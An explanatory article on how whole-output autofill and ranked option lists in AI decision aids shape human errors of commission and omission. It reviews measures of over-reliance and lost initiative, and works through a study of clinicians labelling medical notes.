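# Whole-Output Autofill and Ranked Option Lists in AI Decision Aids

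## The two formats and the errors they can cause

An AI decision aid is software that proposes answers to a person who remains responsible for the final one. Doctors use such aids to read scans, pilots to monitor instruments, and data annotators to label text and images. An aid can present its proposals as whole-output autofill or as a ranked option list, and because these formats give the person different tasks, they can lead to different errors. In whole-output autofill, the AI fills in a complete answer, which the person accepts, edits or deletes. In a ranked option list, the AI shows several candidate answers in order of likelihood, and the person picks one or looks for an answer outside the list.

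### One sentence, labelled three ways

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) use a line from a medical note, "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc", to explain the labelling task in their study of clinicians, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. The annotator has to mark every phrase that names a clinical concept, called a span, and match it to the right entry in a medical vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. This line has five spans. It means that the patient received carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, through an artery for triple-negative breast cancer, and that the doctor will discontinue the drug. Most of the abbreviations could easily be misread. "Pt" could be a physical therapist, "ia" could be an injection into a joint, and "dc" could be discharge from hospital or a Doctor of Chiropractic.

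An annotator working by hand reads the line, decides that "carbo" matters, highlights it, types "carboplatin" into a search box and picks the right entry from the results. Then she moves on to "ia". The search results are also a list, but she sees them only after working out for herself what "carbo" means.

With a ranked option list, the annotator still highlights "carbo" herself, and ten candidate labels then appear beside the text. In Levy and colleagues' walk-through, none of these labels is right for "carbo", so she uses the search box instead. For "ia", the top label is right and she clicks it.

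With whole-output autofill, she opens the note and finds a box already drawn around "TNBC". When she clicks the box, the label "triple-negative breast cancer" is already selected. A green tick accepts the span and its label together, a yellow pencil lets her change the label, and a red cross discards both. The walk-through mixes the two formats, and "TNBC" is its example of autofill. A fuller autofill would box every phrase the AI recognised and leave the rest of the line unmarked.

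It helps to split the job into four steps: finding what needs a decision, producing candidate answers, choosing among them, and checking the result.

| Step | By hand | Ranked option list | Whole-output autofill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding what needs a decision | Person | Person | AI |
| Producing candidates | Person, through search | AI, with search as a fallback | AI |
| Choosing | Person | Person | AI |
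| Checking | Person | Person | Person |

The bottom row is the same in every column, which is a little misleading. Someone who has just found a phrase and picked its label has already done much of the checking, while someone who opens a finished annotation has done none of it. The second person can check whether the labels are right by looking at the boxes, but she can only find phrases the AI missed by reading the unboxed text as if there were no aid, which means doing the finding step again.

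An AI can also take over some of these steps without the others. Levy and colleagues propose a design that fills in spans without labels, so the AI finds the phrases and the person decides what each one means. Many other tasks have no finding step because someone else has already done it. A radiologist who is given one X-ray and one question, for example, does not have to find the question. In such tasks, autofill takes over only generating the candidates and choosing among them. If people do worse with autofill than with a list, the cause may be that the AI chose for them or that it decided where they should look, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which.

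### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, describes it as using automation "in a heuristic manner", or as a rule of thumb, when the person should be actively seeking and processing information.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of experiments. In a commission error, the person follows a directive or warning from the aid without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, also attributes both kinds of error to automation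 bias when aids are imperfect.

In the medical note, suppose the autofill has wrongly labelled "dc" as discharge from hospital and has put no box around "ia". An annotator who accepts the discharge label commits an error of commission. If she never marks "ia", she commits an error of omission. A ranked option list can also cause the commission error, since "discharge" may be at the top and she may click it. It is much less likely to cause the omission, because the list appears only after she has marked a phrase, and an unmarked "ia" would be her own oversight. A list may also lack the right label. If she then chooses the closest available label, the error counts as commission because she has acted on a wrong suggestion, even though the problem began with a missing label.

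Some recent definitions blur the distinction between errors of commission and omission. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, and describes people and organisations favouring its output "even in the face of contradictory information". That wording describes commission well, but it is a poor fit for omission, where there is no output to favour.

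Skitka's first experiment shows both errors in one task. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of a simplified flight simulation, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and gauges. One group had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them which response to make. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, and that every other instrument was always accurate. The other group had no aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for people without it.

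On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. People followed these instructions 3.92 times out of six on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. They did so even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

The aid in this experiment took over the finding step and named a single response. Skitka compared it only with having no aid, so we can't use the result to rank autofill against lists. The experiment does show why omission errors need a baseline, since people also miss things without an aid, and only the misses beyond that unaided rate can be attributed to the aid. It also shows that an aid can cause both errors and still improve accuracy overall. The group with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100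 events, compared with 83.68 for the group without it.

Distinguishing the two errors is also useful in practice, because a remedy for one may do little for the other. According to the FAA standard, early training about automation bias may reduce commission errors among people new to automation, but is less likely to reduce omission errors or the errors of expert users.

### The levels-of-automation scale

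Engineers were sorting formats like these long before machine learning. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their manipulators from a distance, set out a scale of levels running from full human control to full automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, revised it. The FAA standard prints a version with ten levels, which run as follows from least automation to most:

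1. The system offers no assistance.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out an action if the user approves.
6. It gives the user a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out.
7. It acts and then informs the user.
8. It acts and informs the user only on request.
9. It acts and informs the user only if it decides that this is necessary.
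10. It acts with no human involvement.

A ranked option list is at level 3. A single suggestion, where one AI answer appears beside the task but isn't entered, is at level 4. Whole-output autofill is harder to place because its level depends on how answers are accepted. If the person has to confirm each answer, as with the green tick, it belongs at level 5. If the tool counts untouched answers as the person's own when she submits the page, it is close to level 6, because she can only veto them before submitting.

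The standard recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred alternative (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Read literally, autofill exceeds this limit for uncertain medical work. That reading is probably too strict for labelling, because a wrong label awaiting approval harms nobody until someone uses it, whereas an aircraft system that acts wrongly may do harm at once. Still, the guideline's limit falls between suggesting an answer and entering it, which is also the difference between a single suggestion and autofill.

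However, the scale ranks only how much help a person gets with a decision, not how much help they get noticing that a decision is due. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by separating four types of function that a system can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing an action. In their model, when an annotator marks a phrase herself and the system lists options for it, decision selection is automated at level 3, but finding the phrase is not automated. If the system has already drawn boxes around the phrases, it also automates the work that comes before the decision, which a single number from 1 to 10 would not show.

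*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divides control tasks into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The first three match the steps of finding, producing candidates and choosing. Implementation matters a great deal when moving a vehicle but hardly at all when recording a label. Checking is not a separate step in that division, but it needs to be one here because it is the only step that whole-output autofill leaves to the person.

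Level numbers also mean different things to different researchers. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills built two versions of an aid for diagnosing and treating forearm fractures in children. Their level 4 version recommended one diagnosis and one treatment, with reasons. The level 3 version, by their account, let users test and compare their own hypotheses and gave feedback on each. This differs from a ranked option list, which is also numbered level 3 but gives users a short list of the AI's best guesses.

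The experiment tested whether the change of version affected experts and novices differently. With 21 participants, it found no significant difference on any measure, so it is largely inconclusive. For sorting studies, recording who did each of the four steps is safer than relying on a level number.

### Borderline designs

Products do not always fit the definitions neatly. Most can be classified by whether the tool fills in the answer field in advance and what it records if the person does nothing.

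If the top item in a ranked option list is already selected, the list is a form of whole-output autofill for the choosing step, even though the alternatives are visible, because someone who presses "next" without reading submits the AI's answer. An experiment comparing such a list with an ordinary pre-filled field would therefore compare two kinds of autofill. If no item is preselected, the person has to pick one, even if she always picks the top one.

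A single suggestion appears beside an empty field. Its content may be identical to what autofill would have entered, but if the user does nothing, the field stays blank, which is easy to spot afterwards. The single suggestion is a useful middle case for experiments because it differs from a list in the number of options and from autofill only in whether the answer is already entered. Comparing lists directly with autofill changes both.

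Inline autocomplete shows grey text ahead of the cursor and adds it to the document only if the writer presses a key. Each completion is a single suggestion, though a writer may see hundreds in an afternoon. (A phone keyboard that shows three possible next words is a small ranked option list, and autocorrect, which replaces a word without being asked, is a very small autofill.) The length of the completion matters because a writer whose word is being finished has already decided what to say, but when the grey text runs for a paragraph, the AI also does the finding step by choosing which points come next.

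Some tools write a draft, such as a complete reply to an email, that the user must click to insert. The draft is a single suggestion before the click and whole-output autofill afterwards, when the text is in the field to keep, edit or delete. The click is weak evidence of agreement, since people may insert a draft just to have something to rework. The text they keep in the final version is better evidence of what they accepted. The risk of omission exists both before and after the click, because the AI chose which of the sender's questions to answer before the user saw the draft.

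When an annotator labels "carbo" as carboplatin, the labelling platform that Levy and colleagues built puts the same label on every later "carbo" in the note, for her to accept, change or delete. This format is autofill, but it is not pre-annotation, the usual term for labels that an AI places on data before a human annotator sees it, because the label came from the annotator. If she got the first "carbo" wrong and doesn't question the later suggestions, she repeats her own error.

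## Measuring over-acceptance and lost initiative

An aid can cause omissions and still raise a person's total score, as it did in Skitka's flight simulation. In an invented example, a set of notes contains 100 terms to label. The autofill labels 75 of them, 65 correctly and 10 wrongly, and leaves the other 25 blank. Without the aid, an annotator gets 80 of the 100 right, including 20 of those 25. With it, she keeps the 65 correct labels, fixes 8 of the 10 wrong ones and correctly labels 15 of the 25 blanks, for a total of 88.

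| Items | Right without the aid | Right with autofill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in by the AI (75) | 60 | 73 | +13 |
| Left blank by the AI (25) | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| All items (100) | 80 | 88 | +8 |

Recall here is the share of items needing a label that the person labeled correctly. Her overall recall rises from 80% to 88%, but her recall on the blank items falls from 80% to 60%. Initiative is work that a person starts without a prompt from the aid, so the five extra misses are lost initiative.

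This autofill may well be a success, but the total alone can't show that. The annotator gains 13 filled items and loses 5 blank ones, so the aid does net harm if each blank item matters more than 2.6 times as much as each filled one.

### Six measures and the formats they fit

| Measure | Formula | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Over-acceptance rate | Wrong AI answers kept or chosen ÷ wrong AI answers shown | Every format |
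| False rejection rate | Right AI answers changed, deleted or passed over ÷ right AI answers shown | Every format |
| Switch rate | First answers changed to the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's | A suggestion or list that appears after a first answer |
| Search rate | Cases where the person looks beyond the list ÷ cases where the list lacks the right answer | Ranked option lists |
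| Recall on left-out items | Left-out items the person labels correctly ÷ items the AI wrongly left out | Autofill, and any other aid that does the finding step |
| Unedited share | AI drafts sent unchanged ÷ AI drafts shown | Complete drafts |

The annotator in the example has an over-acceptance rate of 20% (2 of 10) and a false rejection rate of zero. A study needs both numbers, because someone who deletes every suggestion never over-accepts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, likewise says that a test of how people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

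A wrong AI answer is harder to define for a ranked option list than for an autofill. The top option may be wrong while the right answer is listed third, or the list may omit the right answer. A researcher who counts only the lists that omit the right answer as wrong will have fewer cases, and probably harder ones, than for an autofill built on the same model. To compare the formats fairly, she should test both on the items where the model's top answer is wrong.

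Studies should also separately count the items where the list lacks the correct answer, since the person can get these right only by looking elsewhere. Their number depends on coverage, the share of cases in which the correct answer is among the options shown. At 95% coverage, only 10 of 200 items can show whether people look beyond the list.

Measuring switch rate requires the annotator to make a judgement before she sees the suggestion, which autofill usually prevents. An experimenter could ask for an unaided pass first, but the annotator would then have already done the finding and choosing herself.

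*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI advice when they should. In twenty, people answered, saw the advice and then answered again. Only four showed the advice together with the task (some experiments did both). Most of this literature therefore measures how people respond to advice after they have given their own answer, which limits how far it applies to autofill.

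Measuring recall on terms the AI missed requires an answer key that includes them. If people made the key by correcting the AI's own labels, it may omit the same terms and make recall look better than it is. Some studies have no key and use agreement among annotators instead, which is a problematic substitute when labels are pre-filled.

The unedited share is the easiest of the six measures to collect, but it is also the hardest to interpret because people are right to send a good draft unchanged. It becomes informative once researchers know which drafts contain errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, planted errors in the AI's output for three of its five tasks. It counted missing an error as over-reliance, and doubting or correcting error-free output as under-reliance. Participants were generally less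 accurate on the tasks with planted errors.

### Why acceptance rates need a control group

Suppose 100 annotators read "Will dc" with the wrong label, hospital discharge, already filled in, and 30 of them keep it. The over-acceptance rate is 30%. But people also misread "dc" without any help. If 22 of 100 annotators in an unaided group choose the same wrong label, the aid accounts for only 8 percentage points of the 30:

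$$\text{excess over-acceptance} = \Pr(\text{AI's wrong answer} \mid \text{aided}) - \Pr(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{unaided})$$

Even those 8 points may overstate the harm, because some unaided annotators will have picked a different wrong label, such as Doctor of Chiropractic. If the autofill only moved people from one wrong label to another, it raised acceptance without lowering accuracy, so a study should compare both.

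The same problem arises with the annotator who has 100 items. Her totals show that she gets 60 of the 75 filled items right without the aid, but not how many she gets right among the 10 that the AI gets wrong. She kept two of those 10 wrong labels, so her over-acceptance rate is 20% however well she would have done on them alone. If she would have got 8 right without the aid, keeping the two wrong labels didn't lower her total, and the aid did harm only on the items it left blank. If she would have got all 10 right, the aid led her to get two more of them wrong.

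*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the control group can matter. The researchers showed online participants an AI model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about, with a short explanation of each. Participants did not have to pick either one. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without the aid and 37.7% for the AI alone. The aid raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong.

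Xu and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as over-reliance. Their qualitative analysis gives that reading some support, since wrong suggestions sometimes distracted people from careful reasoning. But the comparison with unaided people supports only the weaker claim that the aid gave no clear help where the AI was wrong, not the claim that people did worse there than they would have alone. Without the unaided group, a reader could have blamed the aid for every wrong answer on those questions.

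### Relative reliance

A control group shows what an aid does on average, but not which people it persuaded. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to simple acceptance rates on these grounds. When a person's final answer matches the AI's correct answer, she may have recognised good advice, or she may have had the same answer in mind already. They therefore record a first answer, show the advice and ask for a final answer. Then they set aside every case where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two rates from the rest:

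$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected by following right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues measured them in a study of 200 online participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer and then saw a single suggestion from the AI. For half of them, the tool also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose to about 39%, a difference on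 the edge of significance (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance was almost unchanged at 69%.

Keeping the two rates separate is useful because an intervention can move them in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting correct advice than explanations based on features alone, but worse at resisting wrong advice than no explanation. A single combined score could have shown no change. The confidence intervals were wide, and the one for the first difference ran from 0.3 to 32.9%.

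Studies that follow this approach do not always use the same denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that people were misled in only 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct. Taken literally, that denominator includes cases where the AI was also correct and could not have misled anyone. Schemmer and colleagues' unhighlighted group gave up 28% of its correct answers, but that figure covers only cases where the advice was wrong, so the two percentages are not comparable.

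Researchers calculate "over-reliance" in several ways. Raees and Papangelis count the right answers that people abandoned and divide by the number of initial disagreements. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, count switches to the AI's answer and divide by only the disagreements in which the AI was wrong. If a person disagrees with the AI 40 times, the AI is wrong in 10 of those cases, and she gives up a right answer in 5 of those 10, her over-reliance is 12.5% by the first formula and 50% by the second.

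If a person's first answer is wrong and the AI confirms it, she may stop looking, but neither rate counts such cases because both exclude agreement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) justifies the exclusion on the ground that agreement gives no clear sign of reliance. That is true of any single case, but the exclusion still leaves a gap for anyone studying lost initiative. Raees and Papangelis describe an alternative, the "dominance view", which keeps these cases by classifying all eight combinations of right and wrong for the first answer, the advice and the final answer.

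In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, although its normal accuracy was 86%. Participants in the group without highlighting were right on 55.5% of their first answers. Because there were only two possible answers, participants were right slightly more often than the AI when the two disagreed. Keeping the first answer was therefore sensible, but under relative AI reliance, every refusal of correct advice is a failure, and Schemmer and colleagues describe the result as severe under-reliance.

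### The decision-theoretic benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to grading reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, because a person can reasonably follow advice that was probably correct but turned out to be wrong. They also object to yes-or-no grades, which don't distinguish a near toss-up from a case where the AI was obviously the worse guide.

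They also show that the usual definition can contradict itself. If a person with an AI does better than she would alone but worse than the AI alone, she seems to have followed the AI too little. Yet a case-by-case review may show that most of her errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she followed it too much.

Their solution begins by defining the reliance level as the probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the AI and the person initially disagreed. This is the switch rate expressed as a probability. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and always chooses the one with the better expected score. Invented scores out of 100 make the quantities easier to follow:

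- The baseline, $R_0$, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's first answer. If these policies score 70 and 65, the baseline is 70.
- The benchmark, $R$, is the ideal decision-maker's score, say 80.
- The actual score, $B$, is what people achieve with the aid, say 72.
- The constrained benchmark, $R^m$, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did, but can choose on which cases. Say this is 78.

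Guo and colleagues use these to split the shortfall into two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0} = \frac{80 - 78}{10} = 0.2$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0} = \frac{78 - 72}{10} = 0.6$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. In this example, people follow the AI at nearly the right rate, so a warning to trust it less would do little. They need help telling its good answers from its bad ones.

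Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this explained very little of their shortfall in performance, most of which was discrimination loss.

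A second reanalysis covered Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it gave better results than the aided participants achieved in every condition. Even an ideal decision-maker gained little from seeing the human answers, so human judgement could barely improve the result, whatever the format.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why the split matters. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that drew on photographs and written specifications. Some participants could also see what the AI had concluded from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI more, although the researchers had set it to be right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Following an AI that is usually right can raise a team's accuracy even if people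 have become no better at spotting errors, so accuracy alone doesn't measure that ability.

The benchmark has limits for the formats compared here. It assumes a choice between two answers, the person's and the AI's, whereas a list may offer ten. It also requires the answer the person would have given alone, and asking for that answer can change what she does next. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, in which some participants estimated a defendant's risk of re-arrest before seeing the AI's estimate and others saw it from the start. Those who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. A low reliance loss measured by having people answer first may not carry over to autofill, where users see the AI's answer from the start.

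Neither this framework nor relative reliance covers items that the AI leaves blank. One could extend them by treating a blank as advice to leave the text unlabelled. If the 15 blank items that the annotator found with the aid were all among the 20 she would have found without it, her relative self-reliance on blanks would be 75%. But asking her about each term beforehand would point the terms out, so comparing her recall with and without the aid is more practical.

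### What people say about their own reliance

Researchers often ask people how much they trusted or relied on an aid, which takes less work than planting errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its advice. Self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI.

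Trust ratings can be more useful when people get regular feedback. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose 30 cases with a simulated AI, learn the correct diagnosis after each one and rate their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Annotators rarely learn the correct answer after each item, so they have much less evidence on which to base their trust.

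Self-report is weakest for omissions because people cannot report missing a term they never noticed, though they may remember hesitating before accepting a doubtful label. The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study, for instance, were wrong about how thorough they had been.

### Effects that change with repeated exposure

People may search an autofilled page carefully on the first day and skim it a month later. They may also learn where the aid tends to fail and become better at checking it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind. They define four effects, each a difference between average results at the same point in time:

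- Global effect = aid on every case so far − no aid at any point
- Immediate effect = aid for the first time now − no aid at any point
- Habituation effect = aid on every case so far − aid for the first time now
- Skilling effect = aid on every earlier case but not this one − no aid at any point

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Applying the formulas to recall on left-out items can separate causes that a single comparison would merge. Suppose recall is 80% for annotators who never had autofill, 75% for first-time users and 60% for those who have used it all month. The global effect is −20 points, with 5 points lost immediately and 15 through habituation. If annotators who have just lost the aid score 78%, the skilling effect is only −2 points. They can still find the terms, but they search less when the page already has labels on it.

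When the outcome is accuracy, an immediate benefit that shrinks with exposure is harder to interpret. People may have begun to accept everything, or they may have become annoyed with the aid and begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which. Error rates would also help, since accepting everything raises the over-acceptance rate and ignoring the aid raises the false rejection rate.

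Trials often switch the aid on and off at random from case to case, which can hide these changes. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in which a judge saw a risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who sees the score half the time may ignore it to keep her decisions consistent, but respond quite differently once it appears on every case. An annotator who gets autofill on alternate notes may likewise keep the habit of searching.

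Raji and Liu base their argument on mathematical models and simulations of how judges might behave. The researchers who ran the original trial tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no effect, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect one.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the aid, some never do, and the rest either gain it or lose it at staggered times. Under their assumptions, this design gives unbiased estimates of all four effects. With five time points there are ten schedules, so the trial needs at least ten annotators, and many more for precise estimates. A smaller team can assign each person to have the aid always or never, which estimates the global effect efficiently but cannot show how much of it is habituation.

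## Clinicians labelling medical notes with both formats

Levy and colleagues measured over-acceptance and lost initiative in the same people. Eighteen participants each spent about eight hours labelling hospital notes. In Stage 1, some had ranked option lists and some had no aid. In Stage 2, everyone had the lists, and most also had autofill.

The medical vocabulary had 400,000 labels, too many to scroll through, so participants who doubted the suggestions had to type a search, which the platform logged. The researchers could use these searches to measure trust in the aid without asking participants about it.

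The eighteen participants, whom the paper calls clinicians, were fourteen third- or fourth-year medical students and four medical school graduates. All had worked with clinical notes in American hospitals or clinics, so they could read the notes, but a doctor with twenty years of practice might use the aid differently.

Each participant heard a half-hour talk on the labelling rules and then practised on eight snippets, seeing the correct answers and a score after each. The practice snippets had about the same share of wrong suggestions as the real notes, so participants could learn how far to rely on the aid. They then labelled sections from three notes, the first on a video call while thinking aloud and the other two alone.

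### The answer key

The answer key came from an earlier project that shares several authors with this one. Agrawal, O'Connell and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction*, had two annotators mark the same notes independently. Together they marked 1,571 spans, but only 1,152 (73%) were marked by both. They agreed on at least one label for 82.6% of the shared spans. Many of the disagreements about spans came from fatigue. For example, an annotator would mark a term once and then miss it later in the same note. Because trained people miss many spans even without autofill, nobody should expect recall near 100% against this answer key.

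Those two annotators found every span by hand, as a fair test of omissions requires. However, they chose labels with help from a suggestion list, and Levy and colleagues later used the same list algorithm in their experiment, so the key may slightly favour labels that the lists contained. The researchers partly corrected for this by checking participants' labels that were not in the key, without knowing who had chosen them, and adding the correct ones.

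Under one labelling rule that affects the results, annotators had to mark both a compound term and each part of it with its own medical meaning, so "chest pain" produces the spans "chest", "pain" and "chest pain". Agrawal and colleagues adopted the rule because the vocabulary is inconsistent about compounds. For instance, it has an entry for a severe asthma exacerbation but none for a severe exacerbation of COPD, a chronic lung disease.

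### Stage 1: lists of ten labels

Five people worked without lists, six had a full list and seven had a reduced list. All of them highlighted the phrases themselves and could search, so the aid only supplied candidate labels.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the program that produced the ten labels on each list. It worked by matching words, putting exact matches for the highlighted text first, followed by the entries with the closest wording. It broke ties by counting each entry's synonyms, as a rough guide to how common the concept is. It ignored the rest of the sentence, so its failures were fairly predictable. "Hypertension" would bring up the right label, but a doctor's private shorthand often would not.

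The full list had 83% coverage. To make the reduced list, the researchers deleted the correct label for a quarter of the phrases that did not exactly match any entry or synonym in the vocabulary, which lowered coverage to 73%. They deleted a label only where a better search could still find it, and they deleted it every time the same term appeared. The answer key for this stage had 335 items, so the deletions affected about 33 of them.

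Either list halved the median time to label a phrase, from 6 seconds to 3. When the right label was among the ten options, the median was 2 seconds. When the full list lacked the right label, the median was 10 seconds, the same as for people labelling those phrases without a list, so a failed list did not seem to slow people down.

People with the full list also marked more phrases, an average of 375 compared with 337 for people without a list (p < 0.02). Levy and colleagues suspect that easier labelling left them less tired. People had to find each of these phrases themselves, so the lists appear to have increased initiative, although some of the extra marks must have been wrong or outside the key. Median recall was 80% with the full list and 76% in each of the other two groups. The difference between the full list and no list was not statistically significant.

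Search rates depended heavily on the kind of item:

| Items | Searched, full list | Searched, reduced list |
|---|---|---|
| Right label on both lists | 17% | 17% |
| Right label on neither list | 85% | 82% |
| Right label deleted from the reduced list | 15% | 73% |

The first two rows show a good result for lists, since people rarely searched when the program showed the right label and usually searched when it didn't. On the items where neither list had the right label, median recall was 52% for people without a list, 49% with the full list and 48% with the reduced list. These items were hard for everyone, and a list without the right label made them little or no harder.

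Deleting labels lowered recall on the affected items. People with the reduced list averaged 53%, compared with 76% in the other two groups. They searched 73% of the time on these items, significantly less often than the 82% on items where the program had failed on its own.

### Why people settled for a poor label

Levy and colleagues attribute the drop to a "violation of intuition". Participants had learned which phrases the program could handle, so when a phrase looked like one of those, they expected the right label to be on the list. When it wasn't, some took the nearest option or concluded that the vocabulary had no such label. For "echo", some accepted "ultrasonography" when a search would have found "echocardiogram". One person recorded that there was no label for "Diastolic CHF", a form of heart failure.

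The reported figures allow a rough check on this explanation. Suppose people with the reduced list did as well as everyone else when they searched, and always failed when they didn't. Their recall on the deleted items would be

$$0.73 \times 76\% \approx 55\%$$

which is close to the 53% they achieved. Not searching can therefore account for nearly all of the loss. But the same people also skipped the search on 18% of the items where they had no reason to expect a good list, compared with 27% of the deleted items. Violated expectations explain at most the extra 9 points, which would be worth about 7 of the 23 points of lost recall. The rest looks like an ordinary reluctance to search, which costs more on the deleted items because a search would usually have worked.

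Even the extra 9 points have another possible explanation. Removing only the right answer from a list leaves similar labels, such as "ultrasonography", whereas the program's natural failures may have produced ten plainly irrelevant ones. People may choose a near miss whatever they expected to find. Levy and colleagues wanted near misses because real models are often only slightly wrong, but their design can't separate the effect of a tempting option from the effect of expecting the right answer to be listed.

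Only one participant raised the problem of bias, writing in the exit survey that suggested labels "can institute bias due to availability". This participant also had the highest label accuracy on the items where the program had failed. The paper suggests that awareness of the bias may help people resist it, but one participant is weak evidence for this.

### Stage 2: adding autofill

Agrawal and colleagues had hoped that a tool could label the unambiguous terms automatically and leave annotators to concentrate on "the most difficult 20-30% of cases", though they worried that these labels might bias the results. Stage 2 tests that hope fairly directly, because the autofill covered 76% of the 449 items in the answer key and left the other 24%, about 108 items, blank.

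The autofill drew a box around any item in the key whose text exactly matched an entry or synonym in the vocabulary, and selected a label for it. All of these spans were correct. The labels were correct 85% of the time according to the paper's description of the design, though its results section implies 81%. The autofill left blank the items that exact matching can't handle, including many abbreviations and compound terms.

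The researchers randomly reassigned the participants to four groups, all of which had the full lists from Stage 1:

- Three people had lists only.
- Four had lists and autofill.
- Five had lists and autofill, with a flag marking each pre-filled label as high or low confidence.
- Five had lists and autofill, plus some boxes around text that should not have been marked at all.

These numbers add up to 17, although the paper says that all 18 people took part. The unwanted boxes came from real mistakes by two existing clinical text programs, cTAKES and MetaMap. The paper gives the number of unwanted boxes as 21 in one place and 32 in another. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of any result, but both make the smaller percentages harder to interpret.

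### Wrong labels and wrong spans

The median participant with autofill accepted 17% of the wrong labels. If 85% of the labels were right, about 51 were wrong, so this person accepted about nine wrong labels over three notes. Most people accepted between 10% and 20%, but one accepted 8% and another 58%. Skill did not explain the gap, since the person who accepted 8% had below-average recall for their Stage 1 group and the person who accepted 58% had been more accurate than average.

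The errors also clustered on particular labels. For a patient with a persistent cough, the autofill entered "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. Six people accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a patient with apical ballooning, a heart problem. The screen showed each label's category, and a button could show its definition, but none of the people who accepted these two labels opened their definitions. They seem to have judged the labels by their names.

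The paper doesn't report how often people without autofill chose the same wrong labels, so we can't calculate how much autofill increased these errors. The increase was probably large for "persistence", since few medical students searching for a cough seem likely to choose mental perseverance. It may have been small for subtler errors.

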